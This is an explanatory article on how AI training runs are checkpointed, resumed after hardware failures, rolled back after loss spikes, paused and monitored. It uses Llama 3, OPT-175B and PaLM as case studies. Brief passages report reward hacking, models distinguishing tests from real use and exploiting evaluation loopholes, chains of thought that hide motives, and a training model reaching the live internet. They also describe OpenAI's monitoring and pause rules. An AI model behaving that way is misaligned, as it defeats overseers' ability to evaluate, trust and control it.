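# Stopping, restarting and rolling back AI training runs, and why developers cannot always tell what a model has learned

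## What a training run is, and what it means to stop, resume or roll back one

A training run is one continuous effort to adjust an AI model's weights using data or tasks. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and so determine what the model does with an input. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them. Some runs last hours. The largest runs are for pretraining, the first stage of building a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that these take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

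Few runs of that size finish without interruption. Developers stop them because a chip has failed, the model's error has suddenly jumped, a bug is rewarding the wrong thing, or the model has done something it should not have. Their options then depend on what they saved and how much they can find out about the half-trained model.

### One training step

A training run repeats one procedure, the training step, many thousands of times. In pretraining, the program takes a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program compares these predictions with the actual next tokens and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. For language models, the loss is normally the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The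 value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

*Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, gives figures for a small model with 2 billion weights. The model's longest run took 154,391 steps over 7.77 trillion tokens, or about 50 million tokens a step, and ended at a loss of 2.03. A model would get that loss if it gave the right token a probability of 13% every time.

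Next comes the gradient. Working backwards through the network, the program calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. A part of the program called the optimizer then changes all the weights at once, each by a little. Most large language models use an optimizer from the Adam family, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, write its rule in this form:

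new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient has pointed the same way for many steps, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about the full learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is near zero and the weight hardly moves. The learning rate also follows a schedule, usually rising over the early steps (the warm-up) and then declining over a long period. So each update depends on the history of the run as well as on the current weights.

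*GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving training runs faster, treats a run as a series of numbered versions of the weights and optimizer values. Each training step starts from one version and produces the next. Saving a run means copying one of these versions.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text and can continue a given passage. Developers then refine the base model in further runs, many of which use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns from these scores rather than from a text that contains the right answer. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

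Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the average score is 0.25. The two right attempts are 0.75 above the average, and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it. A common method called GRPO uses these differences, usually rescaled, to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The gradient and optimizer then work much as they do in pretraining.

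RL needs more machinery around the weight updates, though. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), an account of training software from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the other parts: a system that generates attempts, one that checks them, one that coordinates the work, and a repeated transfer of new weights to the copies of the model that make the attempts. All of these have to halt when a run stops.

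RL also carries different risks from pretraining. While a pretraining run processes stored text, an RL run may let the model execute code or use tools inside a restricted computing environment called a sandbox, so the model can do damage before it is released. The model also learns whatever behavior scores well, so a badly designed score teaches it the wrong behavior. This can result in reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome.

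### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), part of the documentation for the software library PyTorch, explains that using a model requires its learned weights, and that resuming training also requires the optimizer's values and a record of how far the run had got.

The optimizer's values take up most of the space. Training programs commonly calculate with weights rounded to 16 bits (2 bytes) and keep a more precise 32-bit (4-byte) copy, to which they apply the updates. Adam also stores two 32-bit numbers for each weight, m and v. The total is 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Sun and colleagues give this as the minimum. For a model with 70 billion weights, the calculation is as follows.

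| Saved item | Bytes per weight | Size for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| m, the average of recent gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| v, the average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB |
| Step count and place in the learning-rate schedule | almost none | almost none |
| Place in the training data | almost none | almost none |
| State of the random-number generator | almost none | almost none |
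| Total | 14 | 980 GB, or about 1 terabyte |

The software that Tao and colleagues describe leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them after loading, which reduces the checkpoint to 12 bytes per weight. One of their checkpoints, for a model with 166.7 billion weights, takes up 1,863 GiB (2 terabytes), and everything in it except the three large arrays takes up only 0.04 GiB. Inkawhich says a full checkpoint is only two to three times the size of the model, but that ratio applies to models whose weights have the same precision as the optimizer's values.

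Writing so much data takes time. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) distinguishes synchronous from asynchronous saving. In synchronous saving, training pauses until the file is complete. In asynchronous saving, training pauses only while the data is copied into the host computer's memory, and the file is then written in the background. For a 20-billion-weight model at Argonne, Foreman measured a pause of 23.6 seconds with synchronous saving and 5.4 seconds with asynchronous saving.

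Training would not continue as before if a checkpoint held only the weights, though it would take up far less than a terabyte. Sun and colleagues warn that a run resumed without the optimizer's values can show large spikes or noisy updates. This happens because m and v in the formula above restart at zero. After Adam's usual correction for a zero start, m/√v in the first update is 1 or −1 for practically every weight. Each of these weights then moves by the full learning rate on the basis of a single batch, even if its gradients had been cancelling out for weeks.

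The small items in a checkpoint matter too. If the program resumes at the wrong point in the learning-rate schedule, it may apply a rate meant for a different phase of the run. If it resumes at the wrong point in the data, it repeats or skips some text. A different random state can change any later step that involves chance. Even with a complete checkpoint, the run continues identically only if the software and the data have stayed the same. The Argonne team incorporated 46 updates to its training software in seven weeks, any of which could have changed the random numbers. After each update, Foreman reports, the team ran 50 test steps and accepted the new version only if the loss, gradient size and peak memory use matched the old values exactly.

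### Five things a developer can do

Halting the computation is the easy part. The terms below describe ways a run can halt or what can happen afterward, and these events differ in what they preserve.

Resuming a run means loading its latest checkpoint and continuing from there. The run keeps its progress up to that checkpoint, but the machines have to repeat any later steps. This is the usual remedy for a hardware failure, when nobody objects to what the model has learned. During the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, failures came every few hours, so the interval between saves mattered a good deal. Some checkpoint formats also let a run resume on different machines, with its work divided differently among the chips.

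A rollback returns a training run to a checkpoint from before something went wrong and deliberately discards what the model learned afterwards, including anything useful. Engineers at Google and Meta rolled back PaLM and OPT-175B, two large language models from 2022, when the loss jumped. A rollback requires someone to have kept the older checkpoint, which takes up about a terabyte, and to know roughly when the trouble began. It restores only the training state. If a model in an RL run has sent data to an outside server, rolling back the run does not retrieve the data. Companies also use "rollback" to mean withdrawing a released version of a product and putting the previous one back into service.

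Sometimes a run has no earlier state worth going back to. When the Argonne team tried to train an 80-billion-weight model, three different optimizers broke down at steps 5, 9 and 14, as their gradients grew beyond what the computer could represent. The attempt that reached step 14 used about 6,100 node-hours (a node is one of the supercomputer's machines). Foreman's remedy is a longer warm-up and a cap on the size of the gradient. Both apply from the beginning, so the developer has to start a fresh run with none of the abandoned run's weights. The developer keeps the data, the code and what it learned from the failure, but pays for the computing again. In RL a fresh run loses less, since it can start from the same base model and so keep all of the pretraining.

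A pause is a decision to suspend one or more runs until certain conditions are met. Developers can avoid losing any learning by saving a checkpoint first, but the pause still delays the work. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run until smaller-scale training and tests had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

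An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts a process at once when a person or an automatic check triggers it. The process may not have time to save a last checkpoint, in which case the run loses whatever the model had learned since the previous one. Engineers also use such mechanisms for routine reasons. At Argonne, a watchdog program ends any job that has printed nothing for a set time, 30 minutes in one case. It first asks the job to shut down and then, if necessary, forces it to.

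In real incidents these acts overlap. Under OpenAI's rules of August 2026, a sign that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process is slower than an emergency stop but much faster than a management decision. In September, after a model in training reached the live internet, OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

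### Stopping a run and switching off a released model

A released model is a copy of the weights that a company runs to answer its users. Running a model without changing its weights is called inference. The copy does not depend on any training run, so a developer can stop every run and its public chatbot will keep working. Taking the chatbot offline does not stop any training or delete any weights, and the developer can switch it back on within hours. If a company has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

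RL blurs the distinction slightly because an RL run includes working copies of the model that make the attempts. Stopping the run therefore means stopping those copies as well as the weight updates. After a security incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

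### What developers can see during a run

The easiest evidence to collect is the set of curves a run produces as it goes: the loss, the gradient size and, in RL, the average reward. These curves are good for detecting that something has broken. In the failed 80-billion-weight runs, the gradient became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat. The curves are less useful for judging what a model has learned. The loss of Argonne's 2-billion-weight model dropped each time the team changed the mixture of training text, and a curve cannot show how much of such a drop comes from a better model and how much from text that is easier to predict.

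A training curve can improve while the thing it should measure gets worse. Tao and colleagues train models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and a component that sends each token to a few of them. To spread the work evenly among the experts, the training program adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss. In one experiment, that penalty fell while the imbalance grew.

Test scores come closer to what developers want to know. Foreman warns that "Loss is not ground truth" and recommends regular tests on questions with known answers. But a test covers only what its designers thought to ask. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

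Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write on the way to an answer, and watch its actions. Automatic monitors can search both for signs of trouble, but the actions are firmer evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research, some of it by scientists at Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's motives or goals accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives or goals.

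That leaves the model's internals, the numbers that pass through the network while it works. OpenAI runs small detectors on this activity at every token a monitored model produces, and passes anything suspicious to automatic investigators that use more computing power. It estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. These detectors pick out the patterns that their builders trained them to find. Interpretability research has the broader aim of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have fully explained a few very small networks, including one that learned a simple kind of arithmetic.

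None of this is a readable list of what a model has learned. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule and can look it up later. In a training run, the developers choose the data, the network's design and the measure of success, and the optimizer finds the weights through a long series of small changes based on gradients. A gradient gives a direction and a size for every weight, but it doesn't show which fact, skill or habit the change will serve, and one habit may be spread over millions of weights that also serve other purposes. Bengio and colleagues also contrast patterns that a model discovers in its data with features that people code by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says of the strategies the company's own models have learned: "They arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

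## Llama 3 405B: restarting after hardware failures

Most stops in a large training run have nothing to do with what the model has learned. A chip breaks, the job crashes, and software restarts it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the best public record of this routine. It lists the interruptions during the pretraining of Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Meta used up to 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. Some later clusters are more than six times as large.

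The run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of these stops to upgrade firmware or to change the configuration or the data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU parts | 42 | 10% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
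| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

GPU problems, including silent data corruption, account for 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 64%. (Meta gives 58.7%, but that figure uses a share of 30.1% for the first row, when 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.) People had to do significant work to get the run going again only three times in the 54 days. Software handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

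### Why one failed chip stops the whole run

A failure anywhere in the cluster could stop the whole training run, even though the individual machines were fairly reliable. Meta's full cluster had 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, so 419 interruptions in 54 days come to about one per server every nine months.

This follows from the way Meta divided the work. The weights alone take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, and each GPU had 80 GB of memory, so a copy of the model had to be split across many GPUs. In the main configuration, one copy occupied 128 GPUs, with the layers divided into 16 groups and eight GPUs sharing the matrices in each group. The cluster ran 128 copies side by side on different text. At the end of every step, the copies combined their gradients so that all made the same update.

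If one GPU fails, the other 127 in its copy of the model cannot complete the step, and the remaining copies are left waiting for its gradient. They cannot easily continue without it. The usual communication software needs a complete list of participants when a job starts, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Every GPU therefore has to reconnect and return to the last checkpoint. A slow GPU can also hold up thousands of others. When all the GPUs stop or wait together, the data centre's power consumption can change instantly by tens of megawatts.

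### The recovery sequence

Recovery has five stages: detect the failure, isolate the machine responsible, replace it, reload a checkpoint and replay the lost steps. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, explains them in detail in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The system it describes kept a 9,600-GPU job doing productive work for up to 97% of a three-month run.

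A program that hangs is harder to detect than one that crashes with an error message, because its processes are still running and the log just stops. Without special checks, engineers have to wait for a timeout of about 10 minutes. ByteDance's software checks the hardware directly, every 2 seconds for an operating-system fault, every 10 for a missing GPU and every 30 for a dead network card. Waiting for a timeout can easily be the longest part of a recovery. When a training job at Argonne went silent in May 2026, the watchdog program waited its full 30 minutes before ending the job. Foreman reports that the next attempt began four seconds later.

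To isolate the fault, Meta's engineers used a recorder that logs communication between GPUs, which helps show where a stalled job is stuck. ByteDance's system compares what every process was executing when the job hung. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the program, so the few that differ may be faulty. The system then removes the whole group containing those machines, usually eight machines, although only one or two are likely to be faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the removal of healthy machines because a longer search would leave nearly 10,000 GPUs idle.

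Replacements come from a pool of standby machines that have already passed their health checks and loaded the software. ByteDance sizes the pool to cover 99% of the simultaneous failures it expects, so a job on 1,024 machines needs only four spares.

Then the job reloads its weights and optimizer values. At Argonne this takes about a minute for a model with 20 billion weights. ByteDance avoids slow remote storage by keeping recent checkpoints in the memory of other machines. It puts each backup on a machine outside the group that the system might remove along with the original. Saving this way after every step slowed training by less than 1%. Finally, the machines repeat the steps they had completed since the checkpoint.

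A restarted job sometimes fails again. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, removing a machine flagged by the live checks resolved 32.5% of failures, retrying on the same machines resolved 22.7%, and restoring an earlier version of the training code resolved another 9.2%. Engineers keep changing that code during a run that lasts months, so a new crash may come from one of their changes. The system holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and installs them while the job is already stopped.

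### How often to save

Frequent saving wastes time on writing checkpoints, and infrequent saving wastes time on repeating lost steps. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the best compromise. Let T be the interval between saves, S the time that each save holds up training, F the average time between failures and R the time a restart takes. The time lost for each failure is then

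lost time = (F / T) × S + T / 2 + R

The first term is the number of saves between two failures multiplied by the cost of each. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−F × S / T² + 1/2 = 0, so T = √(2 × S × F)

Young derived the rule for how often to save in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* in 1974. He applied it to an IBM 360/50 installation that took 15 seconds to save and had an error every 14.72 hours, and got an interval of 21 minutes between saves.

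Meta's cluster was far larger, but the best interval between saves is much the same. With 419 failures in 54 days, F is 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. (Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours because they also count planned stops.) If a save holds up training for one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The table leaves out the restart time R, which is the same in every row.

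| Interval between saves | Minutes lost to saving, per failure | Minutes of repeated work, per failure | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37.1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 10 minutes | 18.6 | 5.0 | 13% |
| 19 minutes | 9.8 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 6.2 | 15.0 | 11% |
| 60 minutes | 3.1 | 30.0 | 18% |

If each save held up training for a minute, the cluster would lose 19.3 minutes per failure even at the best interval, or 5.6 of the 54 days (10.4%). Meta lost less than 10% of its time, including restarts, so its saves probably held up training for less than a minute. The exact interval does not matter much, since saving every 30 minutes instead of every 19 would increase the loss only slightly.

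Shortening each save helps more. At the best interval, the share of time lost is √(2 × S / F), so cutting S to a quarter halves the loss. With a 10-second save, Meta's best interval would have been about 8 minutes and the loss 4%. Saxena and colleagues note that S is typically a matter of seconds with asynchronous saving.

Young's formula assumes that failures are much further apart than saves. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, derived a more exact formula for when they are not. With a failure every 15 minutes and saves that take 5 minutes, Young's formula gives an interval of 12.2 minutes and Daly's gives 9.1. Daly also showed that restart time adds to the total time lost but doesn't affect the best interval.

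### Larger clusters

At about 100,000 GPUs, restarting became the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report that the ordinary method still kept 32,000 GPUs doing useful training 95% to 97% of the time. On the larger cluster, a failure came every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10, which left as little as 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Restarts take longer on larger clusters partly because there are more connections between GPUs to set up, which took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Changing how often the model is saved does not shorten this setup.

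Their solution is to stop only part of the run. They divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each a complete copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, its replica restarts while the others keep training. During a training step, the returning replica copies the current weights and optimizer values from a healthy one. At the end of that step, it sends a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient of the others and catches up by making the same update as they do. This reduced the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%, but some steps use less data than others. In trials on 256 GPUs, the method made training somewhat more variable but had no significant effect on the quality of the final model.

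Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system responded to a local failure by continuing with fewer chips, at about 97% of full speed. Each switch took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken 10 minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks to debug the model, so new training took up about 89% of the total time.

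Google's hardware also makes broken chips easier to replace. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes machines in which tiny mirrors redirect light between optical cables, so that a spare block of 64 chips can replace a broken one anywhere in the machine. The Ironwood version has 9,216 chips, enough to run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks in reserve.

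A different approach avoids reloading a checkpoint. Sometimes a failure, such as a brief network fault, stops only the program running on a GPU, and the chip still works. Conventional recovery still discards the up-to-date weights in the GPU's memory. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) puts that memory under the control of a separate process, so the weights and optimizer values survive the crash, and keeps a second training program ready to take over. If the crash came partway through an update, the new program finishes the update from the last completed portion, so the run loses no completed steps.

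On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems. One of those systems took 88 seconds to recover on 64 GPUs, including 53 seconds repeating lost steps. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes, Leto kept more than 95% of the time productive. The simulation covers only failures that leave the hardware usable. If a chip breaks, Leto uses an ordinary checkpoint instead.

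*All is Not Lost* (2025) proposes rebuilding a lost group of layers as a weighted average of the groups on either side. The rebuilt layers are an approximation that further training has to correct, and the method fails if two neighbouring groups are lost together. At a 5% failure rate, it still shortened training by more than 12% compared with the best existing methods.

Partial recovery is easier in reinforcement learning because separate copies of the model make the attempts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which unaffected copies keep making attempts while the part that updates the weights restarts.

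### Silent data corruption

All these methods depend on detecting the failure. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number and continues without an error message. Because the copies of the model combine their gradients at every step, one bad gradient can corrupt the weights on every machine. The next checkpoint saves the corrupted weights, and restarting from that checkpoint loads them again.

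Such errors are rare on any one chip but not across a large cluster. *Gemini* (2023), Google's paper on its first Gemini models, estimated that they would affect training every week or two. On Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, silent corruption or other numerical faults caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each search took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

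Most damage is harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that, in experiments on machines with real faults, researchers could miss the corruption if they watched only the loss. In extreme cases, the corruption made the loss spike and ruined the model. In *TrainSDC* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues looked for the faults that do the most lasting harm. They trained two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and flipped bits in the results of chosen calculations during 1% of the training steps. They compared the loss with that of clean runs, at its worst point and at the end.

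In the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions, faults ranked differently on the two measures. Faults in most parts of the network caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on caused only a modest rise at the time, but the largest difference at the end. The loss curve is therefore a poor way to detect some of the worst errors. Xia and colleagues propose calculating only those numbers twice and comparing the results. Together with two checks that need less computation, this slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8%.

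Most searches for a faulty chip rely on repeating calculations, since the same calculation on the same data should give exactly the same result. During the Gemini 2.5 run, software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared intermediate results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or roughly 15 steps in every 100,000. Google could identify a faulty chip within minutes, which had often taken hours on earlier runs.

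When other tests find nothing, ByteDance looks for the faulty machine by rerunning a reduced version of the training job on different groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, the system first tests six groups of four consecutive machines. If the error appears in the group 12 to 15, one of those four is faulty. The system then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine. If the error now appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. Wan and colleagues needed this method for only 1.2% of failures, but the standard diagnostic tool from the GPU maker, NVIDIA, detects just 70% of silent corruption on their machines.

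Google has also moved part of the search for defective chips into the chip itself. Ironwood uses idle moments to repeat a random sample of its calculations, which doesn't slow it down. Jouppi and colleagues say this has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

If engineers catch a bad update immediately, fixing it takes little computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flagged suspicious updates in models with up to 1.3 billion weights and recomputed the latest step, which largely prevented lasting damage. If engineers find the error only after the next checkpoint is saved, they need an older one, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one.

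They also suggest that, when detection is slow, the interval between saves should be slightly longer than the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that the square-root rule holds whatever the delay. The arithmetic supports the second view, because a two-hour delay adds about two hours of lost work to each failure at any interval, so it does not change which interval is best.

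For a company like Meta, storing old checkpoints is easier than establishing when the damage began. At 14 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up 5.7 terabytes. Twenty of them, saved every 19 minutes, would cover about six hours of training and take up 113 of the storage system's 240,000 terabytes.

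## PaLM and OPT-175B: rolling back when the loss jumps

A training run can also go wrong when the hardware works. The loss may fall smoothly for weeks, then jump within a few steps. Often it comes back down by itself. If it stays high or keeps rising, engineers must decide which checkpoint to return to and what to change, since repeating the same steps may cause the same spike. The best-known cases are two language models from 2022, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, and Meta's OPT-175B. Google's engineers mainly changed the data, while Meta's mainly changed the learning rate.

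### OPT-175B: an earlier checkpoint and a lower learning rate

Meta documented this run unusually well. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the main interventions, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers on call. The log runs from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Training took two months, but Susan Zhang said it would have needed about 33 days without interruptions, according to Teague's notes in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). A summary of the logbook, *OPT-175B*, puts the job's uptime at between 51.7% and 58.9%.

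Hardware failures caused much of the delay. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, estimated more than 70 automatic ones, and replaced over 100 machines. They did not separately count the restarts that followed a jump in the loss, but they explained how they handled them.

The team's biggest decision was to abandon a run. After about ten false starts, some lost to a bug in the code that split the model across GPUs, it began run 11, the first attempt at full training. The run became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.000075 and tightened gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of the gradient. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has a size of 5, the program divides every number in the gradient by 5 before the update. They lowered the limit from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1, and also tried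 skipping batches that produced large gradients, without much success. By the middle of November they had no strong evidence that any version of run 11 would last. They started run 12 from new random weights, with settings as close as possible to the published ones for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size.

Run 12 produced the final model, but its loss diverged repeatedly, and each time the team had to choose a checkpoint to restart from. The loss alone was a poor guide, because a run can become unstable before the loss rises. The engineers relied on two other measurements. One was a scaling factor, which they needed because their 16-bit number format, FP16, cannot represent numbers smaller than about 0.00000006. Many gradients are smaller than that, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients and divides the factor out afterwards. If a multiplied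 gradient exceeds 65,504, the largest number in the format, the program skips the update and reduces the factor. In healthy training the factor soon recovers. Before OPT-175B diverged, the factor tended to crash towards zero, because the gradients kept overflowing however far the program reduced it.

The other measurement was the size of the activations, the numbers that pass through the network, in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues looked for a checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. They restarted from there with a lower learning rate. They had originally planned for the rate to rise to 0.00012 over 2,000 steps and then decline smoothly. According to a talk by Zhang, they actually cut it from 0.00009 to 0.00006, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004, raised it back to 0.00006, and cut it again to 0.000045 and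 0.00003. Early in training, the team also lowered the clipping limit from 1 to 0.3.

The engineers suspected the optimizer, so their third decision was to replace Adam with plain gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight and keeps no running averages. They first imitated it by changing Adam's settings, but discarded the results after finding that one setting had never taken effect. When they switched to plain gradient descent itself, learning soon stalled, and they went back to Adam.

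OPT-175B reached the end of its training, so the approach worked. It is harder to tell which part of it helped, because the team changed the checkpoint and the learning rate together, and sometimes the clipping too. According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal process for systematic experiments, and the engineers, who had three months of computing time in all, made most decisions by debate.

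### PaLM: skipping the data, and a control test

Google's engineers did run a control. In their 2022 paper on PaLM, Chowdhery and colleagues report that the loss spiked about 20 times while they trained the largest model, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run, even though they were clipping the gradient. To remedy this, they restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at that point. Twenty such rollbacks would repeat only about 2,000 steps and skip 4,000 to 10,000 batches.

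To test whether bad text in those batches caused the spikes, the engineers took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint. The loss did not spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that problematic examples alone cannot explain the spikes.

| Starting point | Batches from around the spike | Batches from after the spike |
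|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike | Spike | No spike at that point |
| Different, earlier checkpoint | No spike | Not part of the test |

The cause was a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model. The same batches did not cause a spike when training started from the other checkpoint, so the data alone was not to blame. Skipping the batches prevented the spike, so the weights were not already ruined 100 steps before it. Google's remedy worked about 20 times, but Google did not have an explanation of why. The test does not show what was wrong with the model's state, or that the skipped text was special, since any change of data might have prevented the spike.

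Chen and colleagues looked more closely at small models, with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, whose learning rate they raised until the loss spiked. A few tokens accounted for most of the increase. In the worst case, the text ended in "Command" and the next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model put almost all its probability on the unrelated token "ible", so the loss on that one prediction was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept "ery" as the target, the loss fell to 12.7. The model was in a state where an ordinary phrase could produce an absurd prediction.

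They also tried skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restoring an earlier state of the optimizer. More spikes soon followed. This fits PaLM's history, in which each skip prevented the spike it targeted but others came later. Skipping removes the data that triggers a spike without making the model less vulnerable to the next one.

### What might make a model vulnerable

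Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each points to a different remedy. The simplest is a learning rate that is too high for the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss has a valley, and along one direction it equals c × x² / 2, where x is the distance from the bottom and c measures how sharply the sides curve. The gradient is then c × x. With a learning rate r, plain gradient descent gives

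new x = x − r × c × x = (1 − r × c) × x

If r × c is less than 2, the distance shrinks at each step. If r × c is 3, the new x is −2 times the old one, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley at twice the distance, and the loss quadruples. Training is therefore stable up to a curvature of 2 / r, and halving the learning rate doubles that limit.

This can also explain why many spikes end without intervention. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights in a valley that is steep in some places and flatter in others. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, which moves the weights to a flatter stretch. They settle there because the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11. It is not known whether spikes in large runs work this way, and Adam's update rule complicates the calculation.

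Adam may cause spikes when its running averages are out of date. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, lists this lag and aggressive learning rates among the common causes. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times m / √v, and m, the average gradient, reacts to new gradients faster than v, the average squared gradient. Suppose a weight has had almost no gradient for a long time and then starts to receive a large one, g, at every step. Under PyTorch's default settings, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. After 10 steps, m has reached 0.65 × g but v only 0.01 × g², so the weight moves by 0.65 / 0.1, or 6.5 times the learning rate. If v covers only about 20 steps, as it did for OPT-175B, it has reached 0.40 × g² by then, and the weight moves by about the learning rate. Clipping also helps by shrinking a sudden large gradient before it enters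 the averages.

A different mechanism involves attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It multiplies a vector called a query by one called a key to give every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%. If the scores grow to 200 and 100, the higher-scoring token gets nearly 100%. The model then depends on a single token at each position, and a small change in the weights can switch it to a different one. One remedy, QK-norm, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs to rule out this cause, and still got spikes.

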